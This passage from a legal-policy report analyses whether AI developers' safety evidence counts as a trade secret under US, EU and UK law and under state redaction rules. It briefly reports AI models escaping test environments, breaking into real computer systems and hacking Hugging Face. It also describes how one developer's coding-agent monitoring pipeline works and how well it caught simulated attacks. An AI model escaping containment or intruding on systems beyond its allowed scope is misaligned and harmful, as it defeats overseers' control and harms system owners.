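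Neither mistake changed the result, because the lower court had other reasons for its decision. Both points would still help someone requesting an AI developer's safety report. The Commission could not refuse the request simply because its own experts had read the report, or because the developer had a legal duty to manage the risks.

Breyer also obtained an unredacted copy of one document by his own efforts and put it online during the case. The General Court said this did not affect his right to sue, but ordered him to pay the extra costs it had caused.

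### A credit score and a right to an explanation

A court can also limit a trade secret claim without deciding whether a secret exists. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor credit risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed a score that, inconsistently with the refusal, indicated very good credit, and it said that a trade secret prevented it from telling her more.

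The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. Telling her how a change in her personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Such an explanation often reveals much less than the formula would, so the company may be able to comply without disclosing its secret.

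If the company still believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret. The judges held that EU law forbids this, because a member state may not decide the outcome of every case in advance.

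The ruling applies to automated decisions about a particular person. Most tests for dangerous capabilities involve no such decision, so the ruling does not give anyone a right to see AI safety tests. It matters here mainly for its procedure. The company's claim of secrecy only started the process, and even a genuine secret might have to be disclosed.

### What the AI Act keeps confidential

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Article 78, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain. This duty does not cover the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing wrongdoing. Article 78 also allows the Commission and member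 states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential.

A critique published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this arrangement favors companies because they can often block access merely by asserting that something is confidential. That is a fair worry about how companies behave in practice, but Article 78 governs what officials do with information after they have it and gives companies no right to refuse a request. The Act tells authorities to request only strictly necessary data, so a developer could contest an excessive request, but calling the data a trade secret would not justify refusing a proper one.

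A voluntary code of practice explains the Act's requirements in more detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The table combines that chapter, from *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), with the transparency chapter, as summarized in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

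| Recipient | What the developer provides | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models | Its safety framework and a report on each model, with test results and samples of the model's answers | Only what national security law requires it to withhold |
| Companies that build products on the model | Technical documentation, normally within 14 days of a request | Trade secrets and other confidential business information |
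| The public | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and "sensitive commercial information" |

Under the Code, the developer therefore has to give the AI Office its test results whether or not they are trade secrets. For the public summary, the Code uses a looser term than "trade secret", so a developer that removes a passage as commercially sensitive is not claiming that it meets the legal definition. The summary must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. California's SB 53 is stricter on this one point, since it allows commercial redactions only for trade secrets.

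Someone who wants more than the summary could ask the Commission for the full report under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission might reply that it presumes all such reports to be confidential. Courts have accepted such presumptions for cartel investigation files, where special rules restrict access. PTC lost partly because the EU's medicines laws contain no similar restriction. The AI Act gives the Commission a better argument than PTC had, since Article 78 protects inspections and investigations as well as trade secrets.

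That argument would be strongest while the Commission was investigating the developer. After the investigation ended, Breyer's case would help the person requesting the documents. The research program behind iBorderCtrl had its own rule that confidential project documents must stay confidential, but the General Court still required the agency to examine each document individually. A court might well take the same view of safety reports, and the developer would then have to defend its redactions passage by passage.

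On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. It does not seem to have published a decision yet on a developer's confidentiality claim.

### The United Kingdom

The UK adopted the Directive's definition before it left the EU and has kept it. The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018 repeat the three conditions almost word for word. They omit recital 14, although a British court could still consult it on what the definition was meant to cover. They also omit the Directive's lists of lawful conduct and exceptions. The government left those matters to the existing judge-made law on breach of confidence.

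The UK's older law of confidence often makes the definition of a trade secret unimportant. Under *Coco v. A.N. Clark* (1969), a claimant has to show that the information was confidential, that the defendant received it under a duty of confidence, and that the defendant used it without permission. The claimant does not have to prove commercial value. A developer could therefore sue an evaluator who leaked an embarrassing test result in breach of a contract, without showing that a rival could have used it.

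The defendant could reply that the public needed to know. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The police were using the machines to prosecute drivers, and the Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions. It did not require proof that the company had done anything wrong.

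The documents in that case were effectively safety evidence, since they were a manufacturer's private records of how well its product worked. The defense is wider than the Directive's exception for revealing misconduct, and it would fit the case of an employee who leaked proof that a widely used safeguard does not work. But the court was deciding only whether to stop publication before a trial. The judges also warned that the press is not always the right place to take such information, so the defense would be harder to use for an employee who could have gone to a regulator.

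Developers also give test results and early access to the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department and so subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act exempts trade secrets, but officials must release them if the public interest in disclosure is stronger. A separate exemption covers information given to the government in confidence, if the person who gave it could sue over its release. This exemption has no balancing test, but officials must still consider whether a public interest defense like the one in *Lion Laboratories* would succeed. A confidentiality agreement with the institute would usually protect a developer's results better than a claim that they are trade secrets.

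## Which kinds of safety evidence plausibly qualify

Of the seven categories of safety evidence, private test items have the strongest claim to be trade secrets, while headline conclusions and records of whether a developer followed its own procedures have the weakest. Courts do not seem to have ruled on any of the seven, so the ratings are predictions. A claim rated strong would probably succeed if the developer had described the material precisely and taken ordinary care to keep it secret. A claim rated arguable depends on facts the developer would have to prove, and one rated weak would probably fail.

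### What Anthropic publishes and what it redacts

Companies rarely publish information they think would help their rivals, so what developers choose to publish is evidence of what their secrets are worth. Anthropic's practice is useful to study because the company marks the redactions in its risk reports and gives reasons for them.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal "commercially sensitive or proprietary information" without enough public benefit to justify doing so. A pilot report by Anthropic (2025) used nearly the same rule. Neither version mentions trade secrets, and both weigh commercial sensitivity against public benefit, which the legal definition of a trade secret does not. Under this rule, Anthropic could publish a trade secret because readers need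 it, or withhold a passage that no court would protect.

Two of the passages that Anthropic redacted from the Mythos Preview safety report "for intellectual property protection" were in a discussion of the company's earlier models. One followed an argument that Mythos Preview resembled its predecessors in the aspects of development that matter most for alignment. The other followed an account of researchers deliberately trying to train misaligned models. Both passages may well be trade secrets, but their position suggests that they were about how Anthropic trains models rather than how it tests them.

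Anthropic cited public safety when it redacted an entire appendix of its *Risk Report* (February 2026) and some details about a rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights. It also disclosed a good deal that a more secretive company might have withheld, including that an AI supervisor watching its coding agent caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test, and that most employees who used the agent let it make code changes without approving each one.

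Outside reviewers have published their judgments of the unredacted material. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review of its August 2026 report but did neither. In May, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) published its conclusion that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. If a reviewer can publish such criticism without revealing anything the company wants to hide, conclusions can usually be separated from secrets.

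This is one company's practice, and other developers may keep different information secret. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, so it may gain more from openness than its rivals do.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers some evidence of what developers think as a group. Its March 2025 *Issue Brief* proposed three levels of disclosure for tests of whether AI could help someone cause biological harm. The last column below compares these levels with trade secret law and is not part of the proposal.

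| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples | Trade secret claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General method, models tested, main findings, limitations of the study | Mostly weak |
| 2 | Trusted networks, including agencies, researchers and other AI developers | Detailed methods and analysis, general account of elicitation | Often strong, unless rivals are free to use it |
| 3 | Only those who need it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a security agency | Private test sets, training data, exploitable weaknesses | Strong for the data, weak for most weaknesses |

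The tiers are a poor match for trade secret law because the Forum sorted information mainly by how much harm its misuse could cause. Elicitation methods are among a developer's best trade secrets, yet the Forum would share an outline of them with other developers, the very competitors they are supposed to be kept from. A confidentiality agreement could preserve the secret against everyone else, but a developer that willingly gave its method to its main rivals would have trouble convincing a court that keeping it from them had much value.

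Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish the details of their elicitation, because readers need them to interpret a score, but the experts had too little consensus to put these details in the first tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggested that a developer could publish how many hours it had spent on elicitation, or general principles such as giving the model tools.

How much a developer should publish also depends on what it finds. Under the Forum's approach, a developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold might publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts thought that a developer claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should disclose more than usual, so that others can check the claim. This makes sense for managing hazards, but it has little to do with whether the evidence is a trade secret, because a new way of testing virology skills would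 save a rival about the same amount of work whether the model passed or failed.

### Test items and testing methods

Unpublished test items and datasets are strong candidates for trade secret protection in both the United States and the EU. A developer can identify them exactly, outsiders cannot recover them by questioning the model, and a rival that obtained them would not have to write and check its own. Secrecy is the element most likely to decide whether they qualify, because it is the easiest to lose.

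Developers usually say they keep test items secret because models might train on them. That is a good reason to hide them, but it concerns the test's accuracy rather than the developer's lead over competitors. In court, a developer should instead emphasize what a rival would save by obtaining the items.

Evaluations can also lose secrecy and value if they leak into training data. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had its Claude model review part of the August risk report and then published the criticisms. One was that some evaluations had leaked into training data after a mechanism for excluding them failed repeatedly. A leak within one company does not itself give the questions to a competitor, but a model that has memorized them might repeat them to a customer. The leak also makes the questions less useful as a test.

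The developer may not own the evaluation materials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four test runs in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One outside partner built all four evaluations. The task prompts that members of Congress want could well be trade secrets, but they may belong to the partner, in which case Anthropic might have no federal claim if somebody stole them.

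The rating would fall if the questions became public, if a free test served the same purpose, or if every new model got nearly full marks. Publishing a sample would not lower it, because the remaining questions would stay secret. The Forum recommends that developers publish one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

Elicitation and scoring methods are strong candidates when the developer claims an exact recipe, such as a particular fine-tuning dataset and the settings that made it work. Claims to general techniques are weak. The outcome will usually depend on what people in the field already know, and the EU rating is slightly lower because the relevant circle there includes academics and nonprofit evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can interpret a result more accurately if they know whether the developer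 tested a fine-tuned version of the model. A developer can disclose this without revealing the recipe. If someone else published the recipe, its rating would fall from strong to weak.

### Safeguard designs

Whether safeguard designs qualify as trade secrets is arguable in both places and depends mainly on their economic value. An unusually good filter would be worth copying, and the data used to train it would be as good a candidate for protection as a private test set. Other parts of a safeguard are much less distinctive.

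Anthropic's February report listed ten notable security controls, including hardware login keys, divided networks and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The company said it had tried to align its program with established security standards. A competent security team at another company would already know most of these controls, so the list could hardly have been a trade secret even before Anthropic published it. Outsiders still don't know the exact configuration, but it would help attackers more than competitors.

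The company also described how it monitored its coding agent. For more than 90% of employees, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands and flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A smaller model removed common false alarms, software summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. A rival could build a similar system from this description, but without Anthropic's instructions to the models or its criteria for flagging an action, which could still be secret.

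To raise the rating to strong, a developer would need evidence that its design works better or costs less than generally known designs. A good detection rate is not enough if competitors do equally well with other methods.

### Scores and transcripts

Detailed scores for a model on sale are weak candidates in both places if the developer tested the version customers use, because anyone can run similar tests. Developers also publish many of these scores. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named the cyber evaluations it reported, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, and compared the new models with earlier ones. A trade secret claim becomes arguable if the developer tested a version without safeguards, because outsiders cannot access it.

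Results for an unreleased model could arguably qualify, but Anthropic has published more of them than one would expect if their value depended strictly on secrecy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks, although only selected customers could use that model. The company went further in August with a system it called Model 2, which it had no plans to release at all, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

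In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a broad index of abilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he estimated to be about a month of normal progress. He guessed that Anthropic had not bothered to give Model 2 many general skills because it was meant for internal work.

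That comparison suggests to competitors that Anthropic had a model especially good at AI research and was using it in-house, which might lead a rival to invest more in doing the same. Anthropic also disclosed, presumably knowing that competitors would read it, that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

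Anthropic may have thought the figures it disclosed were worth little to its rivals, or it may have thought they were valuable and published them anyway for the public's benefit. Its redaction rule allows for either. In both cases, a developer would have a hard time claiming a single overall score as a trade secret without evidence that a rival would act on it. Results for each question, scores taken during training, and comparisons between training methods are better candidates because a rival would learn much more from them. The best evidence for raising the rating would be a message showing that a rival changed its plans after seeing the results.

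A transcript deserves trade secret protection only for the secrets it contains. Nobody could describe the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed after the break-ins precisely enough to claim them as one trade secret. A few hundred transcripts that show private test questions or an unusual elicitation method would support a much stronger claim.

A trade secret claim over a transcript that is merely embarrassing would probably be weak in the United States. It would be arguable in the EU, where harm to the owner's finances may support the claim.

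### Failures, incidents and decisions

A developer has an arguable trade secret claim to a record of abandoned methods in both the United States and the EU. The claim depends on the record's value to a competitor, and could be strong if the record covered a long series of trials that the competitor would otherwise have to repeat. For information about an exploitable weakness in a current model, the claim is arguable in the EU but weak in the United States, because attackers benefit from the information more than competitors do. The US claim would be stronger if the weakness revealed a design lesson that competitors had not learned.

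Anthropic has published a surprising number of its own mistakes. In the Mythos Preview report, it said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models. Mowshowitz's list of problems disclosed in August includes letting grading affect the model's written reasoning, training directly on misaligned behavior, and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

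One could call all of these negative know-how, since another developer could read the list and avoid the same mistakes. But safety researchers had long warned against some of them, and a rival does not need Anthropic's records to know it should monitor its agents. A developer that wanted to protect a similar list as a trade secret would have to show what competitors would learn from it.

Records of incidents and decisions are weak candidates for trade secret protection in the United States, again because they lack competitive value. In its account of the break-ins, Anthropic published the cause and admitted that its first search had missed one of the four break-ins. A rival might check its own test environments after reading this, but that benefit is small, and Anthropic chose to disclose the information. The company also published Claude's remark that the decision to raise its risk rating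 "was genuinely contested inside the company", so it would be hard to argue that the existence of internal disagreement is a trade secret.

Records that show whether a developer followed a procedure have the weakest claim to trade secret protection. Suppose a company's safety framework requires a cyber test before every release, and a log shows that staff skipped it once. The log contains no method, and a competitor would not change its plans after reading it. A court might see it as even less commercial than the workforce reports that the Ninth Circuit ordered the Labor Department to release. In the EU, the company could argue that publication would hurt its business, but its claim would still be arguable at best because a company has little legitimate interest in hiding a broken promise about safety.

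An incident record can still contain a real trade secret, such as the launch date of an unannounced product or the technical fix that solved the problem. One question in the letter from Rep. Casar's office concerned which internal Anthropic systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic would have an obvious security reason to keep a detailed answer from hackers, but a competitor could do little with it.

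### Headline conclusions

Headline conclusions about released models are weak candidates for trade secret protection. Many are not secret because the developer has already published them. In August, for example, Anthropic publicly raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Unpublished conclusions usually lack the required economic value because competitors have little use for them.

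A trade secret claim to a headline conclusion would be arguable or even strong until the launch if the conclusion reveals an ability that nobody knew about, such as finding flaws in chip designs. In the EU, a claim to an unpublished conclusion that would damage the company's business if disclosed might also be arguable. Compliance records are therefore a slightly weaker category than headline conclusions, since it is harder to think of one that a rival would want.

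### When competitors publish the same thing

Suppose four large developers publish their models' scores on tests of hacking skill, and a fifth redacts its own as a trade secret. The published scores make it harder to believe that keeping such a score secret is worth much, because otherwise the other four, which also have lawyers to advise them, would be giving away something valuable every time they released a model. The published scores do not make the fifth company's score known, because they describe different models.

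The fifth company could reply that firms differ in what they have to hide. An odd pattern in its scores might reveal a new training method, for example, while a company with ordinary models could publish the same table and lose nothing. This argument is good in principle, but xAI made it in its challenge to California's training data law and failed to support it with facts. The fifth company would have to show the court, under seal if necessary, what its scores would reveal that the others' scores do not.

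Sometimes the fifth company's results differ from its rivals' only in being worse, and then the rivals' openness weakens its trade secret claim. It has more reason than they do to hide its results from customers and regulators, but not necessarily from competitors.

Published material is also a biased sample. Companies choose to publish whatever harms them least, so the fact that four firms release an overall score is weak evidence of how valuable their item-level results are. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Mowshowitz similarly finds Anthropic's candor impressive only if the company is not silently leaving out the worst. Publication required by law is also poor evidence that a company thought the information worthless.

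A rival's publication is much more damaging when it concerns a method that the developer also uses, because it can end the secret altogether.

### Splitting a mixed document

The seven categories rarely come in separate documents. Suppose a developer will release a model in a month, and one page of its internal risk report contains the following findings. (The example is invented.)

- The model crosses the company's threshold for help with dangerous viruses.
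- Without safeguards, it solved 61% of 180 private laboratory problems, while human specialists averaged 40%.
- Before staff fine-tuned it for the test, it solved only 38%.
- The fine-tuning used 2,500 records of failed experiments, chosen and ordered in a way that the page explains.
- The filter planned for the release misses one kind of disguised request, with an example.
- Two reviewers objected to the first version of the test, and staff ran it again.

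Only the fourth finding clearly qualifies as a trade secret, though the company might want to redact the whole page as one. The fourth finding gives a specific selection and order of training records that no outsider could reconstruct from the model's answers, and it would save a competitor months of trial and error. The conclusion and the reviewers' objections have no comparable value.

The 38% figure is the difficult one. Readers need it, because it shows that a less careful test would have made the model look slightly worse than the specialists, when in fact it can do much better. It might make them doubt any other test that the company ran without fine-tuning. But it would also tell competitors that some recipe adds 23 percentage points, which might persuade them to look for one. They already know that fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities, so the size of the gain is the only news,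 and a claim to it is arguable. The company could keep most of that advantage by publishing the direction of the change without the number:

> The model crosses our threshold for help with dangerous viruses. Without safeguards, it solved 61% of 180 private laboratory problems, while human specialists averaged 40%. It scored below the specialists until we fine-tuned it for this test. [We are withholding the fine-tuning method and the earlier score as trade secrets.] Our planned filter misses one kind of request. [We are withholding the details for security reasons until we fix it.] Two reviewers objected to the first version of the test, and we ran it again.

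The Forum would probably be more cautious and keep even the general statement about the filter private until the company had fixed the filter. It suggests that developers share such details more widely after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. The company could avoid that problem by fixing the filter before publishing the report. An outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could read the full page and confirm that the public version was fair.

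Some findings are harder to divide because the method is part of the result. "The model becomes dangerous after an hour of training on this dataset" shows how weak the protection is, but also how to defeat it. The company can still report that a small amount of extra training makes the model dangerous, without naming the dataset. In its published review, Claude made a similar suggestion about an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full from its August report. Claude considered the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and thought the company could have published a more abstract account. Outsiders cannot judge whether that was possible without the full text, but a developer should at least try to write such an account before redacting an entire incident.

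### The ratings

Unless otherwise noted, each row of the table applies to information that the developer has taken reasonable measures to protect and has not published.

| Safety evidence | Deciding element | US | EU | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test items and datasets | Secrecy | Strong | Strong | The items leak, or a public test does the same job |
| Elicitation and scoring methods | What the field already knows | Strong for an exact recipe, weak for a general technique | Same, but slightly weaker | Somebody else publishes the recipe |
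| Safeguard designs | Value to a rival | Arguable | Arguable | Evidence that the design beats well-known ones |
| Detailed results for an unreleased model | Value to a rival | Arguable | Arguable | A rival changes its plans because of them, or the developer releases the model |
| Detailed results for a model as sold | Whether others can easily find them out | Weak | Weak | The developer tested a version without safeguards |
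| Abandoned methods | Value to a rival | Arguable | Arguable | A long record of trials that a rival would otherwise repeat |
| Weaknesses in a current model | Value to a rival | Weak | Arguable | The weakness contains a design lesson that rivals lack |
| Records of decisions and incidents | Value to a rival | Weak | Weak, or arguable if damaging | The record contains launch plans or a technical fix |
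| Headline conclusions | Secrecy if published, value if not | Weak | Weak, or arguable if unpublished and damaging | The conclusion reveals an unannounced ability |

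## What trade secret status lets a developer withhold

The law that requires a disclosure determines whether a developer may leave a trade secret out of a report or withhold it from an official.

Suppose a developer has invented an inexpensive way to test whether a model can sabotage its own monitoring, and the method qualifies as a trade secret. The developer can leave the method out of a blog post, because no law requires the post. It can redact the method from a safety report that California requires, because the state's law permits such redactions. From 2028, Illinois law may require it to show the method to an auditor. If the secret concerned training data instead, California's data law would give the developer no exemption.

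### California's redaction clause

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish its safety framework. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not require test results for models below the computing threshold or for lesser dangers, so a developer needs no permission to withhold those.

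Section 22757.12(f), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

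The word "necessary" should limit how much a developer removes. If blacking out two sentences would protect a method, the developer has no good argument for blacking out the whole page. The clause also contains no general exception for commercially sensitive material, so Anthropic's redaction rule is broader than SB 53 allows in a document the statute requires.

SB 53 doesn't define "trade secret", so a court would probably use the definition in California's Civil Code, which omits the federal requirement that the information not be "readily ascertainable". A developer could then argue for redacting a refusal rate that any customer could measure with a few days' work, an argument that would be harder to make under the federal definition. A critic of the redaction might argue for the narrow definition from the eye implant case, but that argument is weaker here because SB 53's redaction clause,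 unlike federal records law, has no separate category for confidential commercial information.

In practice, a developer may rarely need the redaction clause, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. A developer can write "we used further training to bring out the model's abilities" without giving details, and because it has redacted nothing, it doesn't have to explain the omission. The statute therefore makes it easier to omit a detail than to redact it, although a redaction would at least show readers that something is missing.

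The main limit on leaving out information without saying so is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The invented model discussed earlier solved 38% of a set of virus problems before fine-tuning and 61% afterward. A summary that gave only the lower figure, as if it were the most the model could do, would probably break this rule. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

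### New York, Illinois and the training data law

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original bill, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, had its own definition of "appropriate redactions", which included those to protect employees' and customers' privacy. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that definition with California's clause almost word for word.

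New York requires the safety framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. A developer will have less room to stay general in New York, so it may need to redact more.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that has the same redaction clause and adds a yearly outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require such audits of large AI developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report on the three states, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

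California's training data law, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets, though it does exempt some security, aviation and defense systems (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). A developer with a genuine secret in its data therefore has to write its summary in terms general enough to protect the secret, or challenge the law in court as xAI did.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | AB 2013 (California) |
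|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | January 2026 |
| Subject | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Training data |
| Trade secret redactions | Allowed if necessary | Allowed if necessary | Allowed if necessary | No exemption |
| Developer must explain redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
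| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year | No |

### Amendments and federal law

This account of SB 53 follows the text that California enacted in September 2025, and the state has continued to work on AI regulation since then. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026 after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). By then he had also signed legislation on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). It is unclear whether any 2026 law changed the redaction clause, so a developer should check the current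 code before relying on it.

Congress could also replace the state rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the core of the state laws as inspiration for a possible federal bill. The federal government has so far been more cautious. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. That review does not override a state's publication requirements, and neither does the Defend Trade Secrets Act, since it leaves state trade secret law in place.

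All three states let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard. California and New York allow this for incident reporting, while Illinois allows it for the whole act if the federal standard also requires audits. A federal standard that allows more redaction could therefore reduce what Illinois residents can read, even if no federal statute overrides state law.

### Who checks a redaction

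SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to routinely check whether redacted passages contain trade secrets. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against making SB 53 the national rule, so it had a reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but its complaint seems right about redactions. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", with government bodies able to check what companies claim, yet the redaction clause provides for very little verification.

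New York considered a stronger check in its 2025 bill, which Hattingh notes would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted protocol. The amended act's sections on transparency, reporting and penalties don't include that right. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. The office might use that power to restore some access.

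An attorney general who suspected an improper redaction could still sue. In New York, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The evidence should exist because of the five-year retention rule. The good-faith exception covers statements, not redactions, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly believed it had a trade secret could still have broken the law. But an improper redaction is hard to suspect, because a label such as "proprietary testing method" gives an outsider almost nothing to question. The New York act also rules out private lawsuits, as did the Illinois bill.

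Illinois comes closest to a real check on redactions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, gives the auditor unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on site, take no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement. With those precautions, the developer should not lose its trade secrets through the audit. The auditor reports on compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, including the redaction clause.

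The audit is a weak check on redactions because the developer can also redact the audit report, both in the version it publishes and in the copy it sends the state. If an auditor concluded that a passage contained no trade secret, the developer could black out the auditor's explanation. The auditor also cannot order the developer to publish anything. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, since financial auditors tend to lack AI expertise and AI researchers tend to lack audit experience. Hattingh adds that auditors chosen by the developer may have neither the interest nor the expertise to settle a doubtful trade secret claim. An auditor could still catch obviously unjustified redactions, such as a paragraph that contains only an embarrassing test result.

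### Hattingh's two proposals

Hattingh's 2025 criticism of the draft bills also applies to the enacted laws. A developer could make every redaction honestly and still leave the public unable to understand a model's dangers, because the important information might really be a trade secret. Checking redactions more carefully would not solve that problem.

His first proposal is therefore a public-interest limit. A developer could not redact a trade secret if disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact other trade secrets, or redact on other grounds such as public safety. Legislators could add fixed rules for clear cases, for example that model weights always stay secret.

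Developers could still withhold most of their strong trade secrets under the limit. A reader who wants to know whether a model can help make a virus rarely needs the private test questions or the exact fine-tuning recipe. The hard cases are secrets that a developer cannot summarize without giving them away, such as a new test whose basic idea would let any competitor rebuild it. SB 53 lets the developer redact the whole method, while Hattingh's rule would require the developer to disclose enough for readers to judge whether the test was any good, or find another way to satisfy them.

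Hattingh also proposes a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general, who could challenge any redaction that did not meet the standard. The developer would get a hearing and a chance to suggest another form of disclosure, and would then publish the corrected document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and some state rules on fracking already require companies to defend their secrecy claims if the government objects. Under the chemical rules, members of the public can also petition for a challenge.

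Legislators could make review mandatory or optional, decide how much proof the developer must provide, or assign the review to an independent agency. Optional review seems more practical for a state with few AI experts, though the state would need to see the unredacted text before deciding which claims to challenge. The procedure would be worth having even without the public-interest limit, because it would discourage developers from calling unfavorable information a trade secret.

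### The case for stronger protection

Industry groups think the existing laws already ask for too much. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that exempting trade secrets from disclosure would be better than making developers justify each redaction. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and be expensive to prepare.

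The developers' best argument is that publication is irreversible. The state can order disclosure later if an official wrongly upholds a redaction, but if an official wrongly rejects one, competitors can read the secret as soon as it is published, and no appeal can make it secret again. An official reviewing a testing method may also have trouble predicting what a rival could do with it.

Forced publication could also weaken testing. A company that must publish the details of its evaluations has less reason to spend $3 million on a better one and more reason to wait for someone else's. It might also write fewer candid internal reports. The size of these effects is hard to estimate because developers have other reasons to test well, including avoiding a disaster and satisfying large customers.

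These arguments make a better case for careful review than for unreviewed redaction. A state could keep disputed passages secret until a court ruled, and it could let the developer choose a less revealing summary. Under CCIA's alternative, developers would have no duty to mention their trade secrets, so readers would not know which parts of a safety report were missing, and nobody could ask whether the omissions were justified.

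Hattingh's public-interest limit is harder to defend against the charge of vagueness. Reasonable people could disagree about what the public needs to be "reasonably" informed, and a developer that guessed wrong would face a penalty. Hattingh replies that the developer decides first, and that the limit matters only when the developer cannot protect the secret by describing the information differently. Official guidance with examples would help more, since most disputes would probably concern a few recurring items, such as elicitation methods and scores for unreleased models.

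### Why the early rules may be hard to change

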